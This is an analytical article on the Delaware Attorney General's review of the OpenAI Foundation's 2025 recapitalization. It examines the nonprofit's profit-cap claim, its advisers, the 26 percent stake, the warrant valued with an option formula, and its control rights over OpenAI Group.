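# The Delaware Attorney General's Review of the OpenAI Foundation's Equity Stake and Valuation

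## What the nonprofit owned and what power Delaware had over it

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware charity that controls OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders incorporated it in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At first the charity did the research itself. From 2019 it controlled a for-profit arm, which took over most of the staff and raised money from investors.

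On 28 October 2025 the charity exchanged its rights over its for-profit arm for about 26 percent of a new company, OpenAI Group, along with a warrant (a right to receive more shares later if a stated condition is met) and the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. In the exchange, which OpenAI calls a "recapitalization," all earlier claims on the for-profit arm became ordinary shares.

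Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, reviewed the exchange for a year and then issued a Statement of No Objection, in which she said she would not oppose it if certain conditions were met. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one of her aims was fair treatment for the nonprofit, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". Whether the nonprofit was treated fairly financially depends on what it gave up, much of which OpenAI has never published.

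### The 2019 structure

OpenAI created its for-profit arm to pay for computing power. By 2018 the nonprofit's board had concluded that donations would never cover the amount AGI research needed. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

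In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Each investor's profits were capped at a multiple of their investment, agreed in advance, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. As the journalist Bethany McLean explained in the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell.

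The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Those who held one couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including whether to pay investors. Investors also signed documents accepting that the mission came before their returns. OpenAI warned them that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

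That warning also weakened the nonprofit's claim, because profits counted toward a cap only if OpenAI paid them out. But the nonprofit's board controlled payouts, so the charity was better placed than any investor to turn its claim into money.

By the end of 2024, the structure had more layers. Fortune (2024) described a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit entity.

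### What the nonprofit held

The nonprofit entered 2025 with only about $14 million in cash, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all the value of its assets lay in its rights over the for-profit arm.

Some of that was a direct stake. The nonprofit had moved assets into the new company in 2019, and OpenAI's lawyers say it received in return a share with capped profits, at a fair market value that rested on an independent valuation. OpenAI has not published the size of the share. Reuters reported it as about 2 percent in November 2023, a figure that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) repeats. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal advocates and others who opposed the restructuring.)

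The right to all profit above the caps was potentially worth far more. Simplifying a little, let *P* be all the profit that OpenAI ever pays out and *K* the sum of everyone's caps. The nonprofit's residual claim then comes to

*R* = max(0, *P* − *K*).

The residual claim works like a stock option. It pays nothing until *P* passes *K*, then collects every further dollar. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi cites a rough estimate of *K* by the financial columnist Matt Levine, about $272 billion. If that is right, lifetime payouts of $250 billion would leave the claim worthless, while payouts of $1 trillion would make it worth $728 billion. The claim's value in 2025 therefore depended almost entirely on how likely an enormous success seemed.

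OpenAI's founders had talked as though profits were quite likely to exceed the cap on investors' returns. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that if it succeeded it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, told the Chicago Booth podcast that when she first heard of the cap she thought the nonprofit would never see any money. She changed her mind because investors wanted the cap removed, reasoning that if they cared about a limit of 100 times, they must have expected to exceed it. Her inference seems fair but not conclusive. OpenAI's lawyers blamed the complexity of the old structure, which did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity", and an investor might dislike an unusual contract without expecting to reach its cap.

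The nonprofit also had management control, meaning that its board could run the business and dismiss its chief executive. The board used the power of dismissal once, in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman came back with a largely new board. McLean took the episode as proof that the board was "toothless". Any valuation of the nonprofit's control has to account for this episode, because a power is worth less if its holder cannot safely use it.

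Finally, the nonprofit held the right to govern AGI. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, except AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have declined to sell AGI if it judged that best for humanity. No market exists for such a right, and Not For Private Gain counts it as lost in the recapitalization, apart from what remains in the Foundation's say over safety decisions and board appointments.

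### The caps that nobody outside has seen

Outsiders most need the sum *K*, but they don't have it because OpenAI negotiated each cap privately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, corrects the common belief that every investor's cap was 100 times their investment. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently referring to new investors. The post does not establish how employees' equity worked.

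Bloomberg found in documents disclosed in the United States that Microsoft originally aimed to make $92 billion from an investment of about $13 billion, according to Fahrutdinov, writing for the financial news site Oninvest. That is roughly seven times its money, which would fit Altman's remark. However, this was a target, and nothing confirms that it was also a cap.

The Information and The Economist both reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. This is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI had not acknowledged any such change when the forum post appeared, and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain complained that the details of the current caps were still secret.

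If the increase compounds, a cap of 100 times passes 200 times after four years and 600 times after ten. Each increase raises *K*, so OpenAI would have to earn more before the nonprofit received its share of the profits. If the change took effect, the nonprofit had lost part of its upside before the recapitalization, and a fair price in October 2025 would be based on a smaller claim than the one OpenAI announced in 2019.

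### Why a charity has to get a fair price

A charity has no owners, and the law requires its assets to serve its purpose, so if it sells an asset for less than it is worth, the buyer gains at the public's expense. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* applied this to the profit caps. Removing them transfers an asset from the nonprofit to investors, and private investors must pay full market value for a charitable asset, in this case with shares. Valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, at a time when investors valued all of OpenAI at $157 billion.

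For the recapitalization, fair value is what a well-informed, independent owner would have accepted for the rights the nonprofit gave up. Independence matters because the people who agreed to the price for the nonprofit were its directors, and the nonprofit's main activity was the business on the other side of the deal.

OpenAI's lawyers objected to this framing of the deal. They wrote that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion, because the nonprofit would keep control. They argued that the nonprofit's assets therefore should not be valued as if control were changing hands, and that the critics' precedents did not apply. Those precedents were cases from the 1990s in which nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies, and the lawyers added that some of them rested on a California statute that covers only health facilities.

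The argument is somewhat persuasive about control, but much less so about money. The same letter describes the nonprofit as giving up "its current economic interests" in the for-profit arm for shares in the new company, and such an exchange has a price whatever it is called. Under the old terms, gains beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit alone. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in OpenAI Group's value.

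California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, evidently thought the price mattered. In an agreement with OpenAI, he promised not to object, relying on the exchange being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit (California Attorney General, 2025). That is a looser condition than full market value, since a range of prices can be reasonable.

### What Jennings could do

Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, because a charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors sell its assets too cheaply. Jennings's office identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", whereas most charities serve a narrower group, such as patients, students or the poor of a particular town.

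Jennings had authority because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware. Chan Loui explained on the podcast that the state where an organisation incorporates oversees its purpose and governance, and that California also claimed a role because nearly all the charitable assets were there. Jennings could demand a proper process, hire experts, negotiate and go to court. Chan Loui believed an attorney general could also replace a charity's directors.

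Jennings said she would not oppose the deal, but she did not formally approve it or set its price. Bonta's agreement spells out the limits of such a statement, noting that he relied on information OpenAI had supplied, made his position contingent on its accuracy, and reserved all his rights.

An objection from Jennings would still have hurt OpenAI. Its lawyers admitted that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. According to Chan Loui, the deadline for the latest round was the end of 2025. A lawsuit that dragged on could have cost OpenAI billions, so Jennings had most of her leverage before the deal closed. Afterwards, she would have had to ask a judge to unwind it, which Chan Loui expected to be "messy". Directors also usually carry insurance against personal liability.

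Delaware courts have two main tests for directors' decisions, and the choice between them would have determined how closely a judge examined the price. Under the business judgment rule, the default, a court does not overturn the decisions of directors who acted in good faith and on adequate information. Under the stricter "entire fairness" test, which applies when the decision-makers have serious conflicts of interest, the directors must show that both the process and the price were fair.

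A recent case shows how hard it is to get from the first test to the second. Business Law Today's *Current Month (February 2025)* (2025) reports that stockholders of the travel company Tripadvisor challenged its move from Delaware to Nevada, arguing that the move would shield its directors and controller from lawsuits. The trial court accepted that as a conflict. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and applied the business judgment rule, because the stockholders had not alleged specific enough facts.

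In a suit over OpenAI, Jennings could have pointed out that Altman sat on the nonprofit's board while running the business, and that all but one of the nonprofit's directors were to sit on OpenAI Group's board as well. Not For Private Gain adds that some directors whom OpenAI counts as independent have ties to it through other companies. OpenAI would have answered that most of its directors were independent. The Tripadvisor case concerned a for-profit company, so it is only a rough guide to how a judge would treat a charity. Entire fairness seems the better standard if the conflicts were real, but Jennings never asked a court to decide.

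### The review, from October 2024 to October 2025

Delaware's intervention was unusual. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, Jennings's spokesperson, Mat Marshall, said such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Chan Loui, who thinks of Delaware as a hands-off state, was surprised that it stepped in.

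Jennings opened the review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a conventional for-profit business. Under the plan OpenAI published on 27 December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become separate from it and fund work in health care, education and science. Chan Loui called this "a typical corporate foundation". Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that, within days of the plan's publication, Jennings had disclosed her investigation in a brief to the federal court in California hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

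In April 2025, Not For Private Gain urged both attorneys general to stop the plan, arguing that it would give a for-profit enterprise control of AGI. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta the same month. On 5 May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI reversed itself and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

Immediately after the reversal, Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked what "control" would mean and whether the profit caps would survive. OpenAI's announcement made clear that the caps were going, which left the attorneys general to settle how much of the new company the nonprofit should get in return.

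Jennings spent the following months working on that question and the safety terms, with the investment bank Moelis & Company as her financial adviser. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final deal on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its agreement on 27 October after "extensive negotiations", as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) called them. On 28 October Jennings announced that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the exchange the same day.

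## How the state and OpenAI's board checked the price

Jennings and OpenAI's board each had financial advisers review the exchange before it closed. Neither has published a valuation. Outsiders know who did much of the checking and what OpenAI promised the two states, but not how anyone arrived at the Foundation's 26 percent stake.

### The advisers on the state's side

Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, represented the state in its talks with OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jennings backed him with lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis. The Delaware Department of Justice called both its lawyers and Moelis independent and said it had hired them "to fully analyze the proposed transaction".

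Delaware's usual cases involve hospitals, so Lefkon probably had little experience valuing a company like OpenAI. Moelis could question OpenAI's figures for him, but how hard it did so is unknown. In her announcement, Jennings did not say whether Moelis built its own valuation or reviewed one that OpenAI supplied. A bank that only reviews a company's model may catch errors in it and still accept its basic assumptions. Jennings also left out Moelis's conclusions and its fee.

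Jennings coordinated with Bonta, who also had advisers, though his agreement with OpenAI does not name them. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had conducted "a robust investigation" over a year and a half. He said it had won assurances that charitable assets would go to their intended purpose, safety would come first, and OpenAI would stay in California, but he did not mention the price.

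Jennings also wanted the nonprofit to have fair access to OpenAI's technology, and the terms for this are clearer. Under paragraph 13 of the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, AI models, staff time and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Delaware's statement has a matching paragraph, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The access could be valuable if OpenAI's models keep improving, but nobody has published an estimate, and OpenAI has kept secret the contract that sets out the details.

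### The advisers on OpenAI's side

In October 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, promising that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". Later that month, Fortune (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had hired the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley, to help work out how much of the new company Microsoft should own in return for its investments.

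Any percentage point of equity that went to Microsoft had to come from the nonprofit, the employees or the other investors. At a valuation of $500 billion, each point was worth $5 billion. Goldman's client was OpenAI as a whole, which left the bank poorly placed to argue for one owner against the others, so the nonprofit needed someone whose only job was to argue for it.

The nonprofit may have had its own financial adviser. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman said the nonprofit would receive shares "in an amount supported by independent financial advisors". After the exchange closed, OpenAI wrote that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board and that the directors had approved the terms unanimously. It did not name the advisers or disclose their fees. Goldman could have been one of them, but nothing confirms that.

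It is also unclear whether the nonprofit had its own lawyers. Renny Hwang, who signed the California agreement with Bonta on its behalf, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company on the for-profit side. The nonprofit's board could have had separate lawyers during the talks over price, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose whether it did.

Early in the process, Transformer had described a better arrangement, in which valuation lawyers for the charity would negotiate a split with lawyers for the company and its investors. Chan Loui doubted that the board would do this, because she thought the remaining directors were friendly to Altman.

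The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the price was fair, because the two boards overlapped heavily. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* also cited research by two watchdog groups on three directors, Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, who all ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or stood to benefit from its commercial success. Boards with conflicts like these often form a special committee of directors who have no interest in the other side of the deal, and give it its own bank and lawyers and the power to reject the deal. OpenAI's public account mentions only the board's vote.

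### What a fairness opinion can establish

Altman's phrase "supported by independent financial advisors" suggests a fairness opinion, a financial adviser's judgment that a deal's terms fall within a reasonable range for one party. Boards ask for these opinions partly to protect themselves. The opinions became routine after the Delaware Supreme Court found in 1985 that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent when they approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without a proper valuation.

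A bank preparing a fairness opinion starts with the company managers' forecasts of revenue, costs and profit, which it usually takes as given. It then values what its client is giving up and what it is getting, using several methods, such as discounting future cash flows to their value today or comparing prices investors have paid for similar companies. Each method produces a range. If the terms fall within or above the ranges, the bank writes a short letter saying that, as of that date, the deal is fair to its client "from a financial point of view."

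Such a letter does not show that the client got the best price available. For example, if a bank had valued the nonprofit's rights at between $80 billion and $180 billion, an exchange worth either $90 billion or $170 billion would have passed.

The forecasts matter more than usual in OpenAI's case because of the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps. Suppose OpenAI will either pay out $1 trillion over its lifetime, which would make the claim worth $728 billion on Levine's rough estimate of the caps, or never reach the caps. If managers put the chance of the $1 trillion payout at 10 percent, the claim's expected value is about $73 billion, and at 20 percent it is about $146 billion. Both figures would be lower after allowing for the wait before any payout. A careful bank could therefore find $130 billion generous for this claim on the first forecast and too little on the second.

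The people who supplied the forecasts may also have stood to gain from cautious ones. Employees held equity, and a lower value for the nonprofit's claim would leave more of the new company for everyone else. Not For Private Gain proposed judging the exchange by the financial projections that OpenAI had shown investors. This seems a sensible safeguard, because a company has good reason to be optimistic when it is raising money, and OpenAI would not be able to use lower projections with the charity.

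Fees can also bias a fairness opinion, because banks often earn most of their fee only if the deal closes. US rules require a bank to disclose such an arrangement when its opinion goes to public shareholders, but OpenAI had no public shareholders.

OpenAI has not published a fairness opinion, and neither it nor the attorneys general have said that one exists. In May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said the nonprofit had given up significant value in the recapitalization without adequately evaluating what it received in return. He made the same criticism of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Schizer relied on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume, and Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer couldn't value OpenAI's intellectual property.

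John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, disputed Schizer's view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. He complained, according to Local News Matters, that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them. The criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the board had such an analysis. Neither outlet's account of the testimony mentions a fairness opinion, which would have been an obvious reply to Schizer, but both accounts are brief.

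The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the dismissal was not a ruling that 26 percent was a fair price.

### The financial clauses in the two states' documents

Bonta's agreement has 28 numbered paragraphs and mentions the price only in paragraph 22, where he promises not to object. He cites the fairness of the price there as something he relied on, not as his own finding.

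The same paragraph attaches three conditions to his promise. OpenAI's business must not change so much that its information needs updating, OpenAI must not have left out any material fact, and the nonprofit's board must approve the deal. The last condition adds little because the board has conflicts of interest.

In paragraph 28, Bonta added that he was relying "solely" on OpenAI's information and representations, and that he knew of no facts to the contrary. The information includes whatever OpenAI's advisers gave to Bonta or his advisers, so it would include a bank's valuation if OpenAI's advisers provided one.

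Lawyers put clauses like these into agreements to protect their clients. If OpenAI misled Bonta, his promise not to object would lose its basis. The clauses don't show that his staff accepted OpenAI's figures without checking them, and he had advisers. But the agreement doesn't prove that California found the price fair.

Paragraph 22 also uses the phrase "from a financial point of view", which is standard in fairness opinions. The lawyers who drafted the paragraph may have been working from such an opinion from OpenAI's advisers, but they may equally have just used familiar wording.

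It is less clear whether Delaware's Statement of No Objection has a similar clause. None of the eight commitments in Jennings's summary concerns the fairness of the price. Not For Private Gain's comparison, which matches 19 paragraphs of Delaware's statement to paragraphs in California's agreement, does not mention the price either. But it also leaves out California's paragraph 22, so the omission is weak evidence that Delaware has no such clause. Obsolete reported that both attorneys general made their decisions depend on OpenAI meeting their conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

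Neither California's 28-paragraph agreement with OpenAI nor Jennings's eight published commitments set the size of the nonprofit's stake or guarantee that it will stay at 26 percent. That figure comes from OpenAI's own account of the exchange. In paragraph 25 of the California agreement, Bonta and OpenAI agreed that they had no other understandings about the matter, which rules out a binding side agreement between them on the price.

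### How the offer grew during the review

The first reported figure for the nonprofit's stake was much lower than the final one. In January 2025, OpenAI was in talks to value its charitable arm at $30 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (2025). Not For Private Gain calculated that this was 19 percent of the $157 billion valuation investors had given OpenAI in October 2024, but 9 percent of the reported $340 billion valuation at which the company was already raising money.

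OpenAI gave the next figure on 11 September, when *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the stake would exceed $100 billion, without giving a percentage. On 28 October, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the stake at about $130 billion and announced the warrant, which the September statement had not mentioned.

| Date | Value of the stake | Valuation of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share |
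|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $30 billion, in reported talks | $157 billion or $340 billion | 19% or 9% |
| September 2025 | More than $100 billion | Not stated | More than 20%, if the valuation was $500 billion |
| October 2025 | About $130 billion | About $500 billion | 26% |

The stake's value more than quadrupled in nine months. A good part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose, so Obsolete overstated the case when it attributed the stake's final size entirely to the valuation. If the nonprofit had started at 19 percent and stayed there, its shares would have been worth about $96 billion in October, which means the larger percentage added about $34 billion. With a starting point of 9 percent, those figures become about $44 billion and $86 billion. Both calculations are rough because the January figure came from a press report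 about unfinished talks.

In January the nonprofit was still due to lose control of the business, and a seller who gives up control would normally expect more shares in return. By October it was keeping the power to appoint the company's directors and getting a larger percentage. The offer therefore improved by more than the change in percentage shows.

Jennings and Bonta can take a good deal of credit for the change on control, which OpenAI itself attributed partly to talks with them.

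There is less evidence on price. Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation" and said she had worked to ensure that the nonprofit's interests "were well represented", so Lefkon and Moelis may well have pushed for more shares. But neither attorney general has publicly claimed to have raised the percentage, though both listed other concessions they had won. They may have kept quiet because the talks were confidential.

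Musk and Microsoft also put pressure on the price. Musk attempted a takeover in February 2025, which gave the board a reason not to value the nonprofit's rights too low. Microsoft, which could block the deal, was bargaining for its own share. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) reported the September figure and said OpenAI was close to resolving "painful negotiations" with Microsoft. The nonprofit's share may have been settled largely in those talks.

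The review probably helped even if Jennings never asked for a particular number. OpenAI's directors knew that Moelis would examine whatever they agreed to and that Jennings could sue, which made a low figure riskier. Moelis's analysis, or a record of the offers OpenAI made between January and September 2025, would show whether the states did more than discourage a low figure.

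## What the Foundation received: shares, a warrant and control

OpenAI publicly valued only the ordinary shares the Foundation received, at about $130 billion. It gave no value for the warrant, the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, or the free use of the company's staff and technology.

### The shares

According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group when the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The whole company was valued at about $500 billion.

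Microsoft (2025) valued its holding at about $135 billion and said it owned 27 percent "on an as-converted diluted basis". "As-converted" means counting every security that can turn into ordinary shares as if it already had. "Diluted" normally means also counting shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees. OpenAI doesn't say whether it calculated the Foundation's 26 percent, which excludes the warrant, on the same basis, but the holdings add up to 100 percent, which suggests that it did.

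Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent. Those rounds diluted it to 27 percent, meaning that Microsoft's percentage fell because OpenAI issued new shares to others. The drop implies that the new investors got about 17 percent of the company.

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid in $11.6 billion of that by the end of September 2025, according to Parameter, a financial news site that cites Microsoft's filings. Its stake was worth almost 12 times what it had paid in, and far more than the $92 billion it had reportedly aimed to make. Outsiders could not make this comparison during the talks. Francine McKenna, who writes the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, noted that Microsoft first disclosed meaningful details about the value of its investment on the day the exchange closed.

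Microsoft had leverage because it could block the deal and because OpenAI wanted to change its existing contracts with Microsoft. Fortune reported that the new terms lifted long-standing restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. In return, it got rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any AGI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nolan (2025) judged in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft appeared "on the surface" to have won substantial concessions.

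Microsoft also keeps its share of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI pays this money before shareholders get anything, which slightly lowers the value of every share, including the Foundation's. Microsoft therefore has valuable contracts in addition to a stake almost equal to the Foundation's.

The $130 billion figure may be a little high for another reason. OpenAI says all its owners now hold "the same type of traditional stock". But *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, Donovan's blog post for a firm that sets up companies, reports that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares alongside 17.9 billion common ones. Owners of preferred shares usually get their money back before common shareholders if a company fails or is sold cheaply. Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation's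 stake as common equity, so if recent investors hold preferred shares with that protection, each of the Foundation's shares is worth somewhat less than those investors paid per share. The difference would normally disappear when OpenAI lists its shares, because preferred shares usually convert into common ones then.

### How the warrant works

The warrant pays only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. That requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year.

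According to OpenAI, the warrant's condition depends on the share price when the warrant expires. Not For Private Gain describes the condition as a tenfold rise "within 15 years" and raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. On OpenAI's wording, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the shares reached 12 times their starting price in 2033 but fell to 9 times by expiry in 2040. The Foundation therefore has less reason to hurry than Not For Private Gain suggests, though it still gains from a high price in 2040.

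The condition is based on the share price, so the company value needed to meet it depends on how many shares exist. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would make the company worth $5 trillion. If it had 50% more shares by 2040, the same share price would make it worth $7.5 trillion, though much of the extra value would have come from money new investors had put in.

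OpenAI has not disclosed the number of shares the warrant covers, *N*, or the exact strike price, *X*, above which it starts to pay. It describes a warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, which could be very expensive to use. At ten times the October price, buying 10 percent of the company would cost $500 billion. But OpenAI also says that the Foundation gets more equity the further the share price exceeds the set price. That fits a common arrangement in which the holder pays no cash and the company keeps back enough shares to cover the cost. If the share price at expiry is *S*, and *S* is above *X*, the holder then receives

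*N* × (*S* − *X*) / *S* shares.

This formula is an inference from OpenAI's description. If it is right, and the strike price is exactly ten times the October 2025 price, the Foundation would get one eleventh of *N* if the shares reached 11 times that price, and half of *N* at 20 times. It would get less than *N* at any share price.

Suppose the warrant covers 10 percent of the company's October 2025 shares, and that this 10 percent was then worth $50 billion. If the share price rose to 11 times its October level, the warrant would pay out shares worth $50 billion. The Foundation's original shares, if it had kept them all, would be worth $1.43 trillion, so the warrant would add only 3 or 4 percent to its wealth. At 20 times the October price, the warrant would pay out shares worth $500 billion, adding 19 percent to original shares worth $2.6 trillion.

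OpenAI says the warrant would bring "significant additional equity", but Zvi complained that nobody outside the company knows what "significant" means. OpenAI also says the Foundation's shares and warrant position it to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. This claim is little guide to the warrant's size, because Microsoft's initial stake was only about one percentage point larger than the Foundation's. A warrant over 2 percent of the shares would close that gap if the share price reached 20 times its October level.

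### What the tax filing suggests about the warrant's size

The best indication of the warrant's size is the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained in December 2026. According to the Times, as quoted by Slashdot, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025. It also held rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, which the 26 percent figure does not include. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same figures.

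Those rights are very probably the warrant. OpenAI has not mentioned any other right the Foundation has to receive shares, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, describes the $167 billion as the value of holdings that include shares and warrants.

If $26.8 billion is the warrant's estimated value, a standard option formula can show roughly how many shares it covers. The Black–Scholes formula gives the value today, *c*, of the right to buy one share at a set price on a future date:

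*c* = *S*₀Φ(*d*₁) − *X*e^(−*rT*)Φ(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = [ln(*S*₀/*X*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*)

*d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*

Here *S*₀ is today's share price, *T* is the number of years until expiry and *r* is the interest rate. Φ(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d*. The volatility, *σ*, measures how much the share price tends to move in a year. It matters most for this warrant because the warrant pays out only if the share price rises extremely high.

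Take a strike price of ten times the year-end share price, 15 years to expiry and an interest rate of 4 percent. At 60 percent volatility, *d*₁ is 0.43 and *d*₂ is −1.89, which makes the right to one share worth 51 percent of the current share price. A warrant worth $26.8 billion would then cover shares worth about $53 billion. If the Foundation's $140.2 billion in equity was still 26 percent of the company, OpenAI was worth $539 billion, so the warrant would cover about 10 percent of it. Lower volatility implies a larger warrant:

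| Assumed volatility | Value of the right to one share | Implied size of the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% of the share price | 24% of the company |
| 50% | 36% of the share price | 14% of the company |
| 60% | 51% of the share price | 10% of the company |

Using ten times the October price as the strike changes these sizes by at most about one percentage point. At 20 times the October price, the payout would range from $500 billion for a warrant covering 10 percent of the company to $1.2 trillion for one covering 24 percent.

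Which row applies depends on the volatility that the Foundation's valuers assumed, which is not public. A high assumption would make a small warrant look valuable. At 60 percent, the formula gives the warrant only about a 3 percent chance of paying off, after adjusting for risk, but when it does, the shares are worth on average about 42 times their current price, which would value OpenAI at more than $20 trillion. Companies usually become less volatile as they grow, so 60 percent for 15 years seems high. If the valuers assumed 60 percent and 40 percent is more accurate, the warrant was worth about $11 billion.

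The New York Times's wording could also mean that $26.8 billion is the current price of the shares the warrant covers. The warrant would then cover only 5 percent of the company and be worth between $5 billion and $14 billion. This reading seems less likely, because the newspaper counts the full $26.8 billion towards the Foundation's total assets.

OpenAI's accounts might settle the question. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports, from audited documents, that the company recorded a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". The Foundation's warrant could be a liability for OpenAI Group, but Zitron does not say who held the warrant in these accounts or how much of the loss came from it.

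### Control and free services

The Foundation appoints directors through Class N stock, which only it holds. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they point out that Class N stock is separate from the 26 percent stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the company's board. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

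Class N stock also gives the Foundation a veto over some decisions that affect its wealth. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or a material part of its assets, change the mission, or issue more Class N stock. In most cases it also needs approval to issue shares whose holders can vote in director elections. The Foundation has no general veto over issuing other kinds of shares, so Class N stock does not fully protect it from dilution.

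The Foundation's control is also incomplete because other shareholders can remove directors it has appointed. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent stake means that about 90 percent of the other votes would be needed to remove a director against its wishes. If it sold all its ordinary shares, 67 percent would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but selling shares to pay for grants would make its directors easier to remove.

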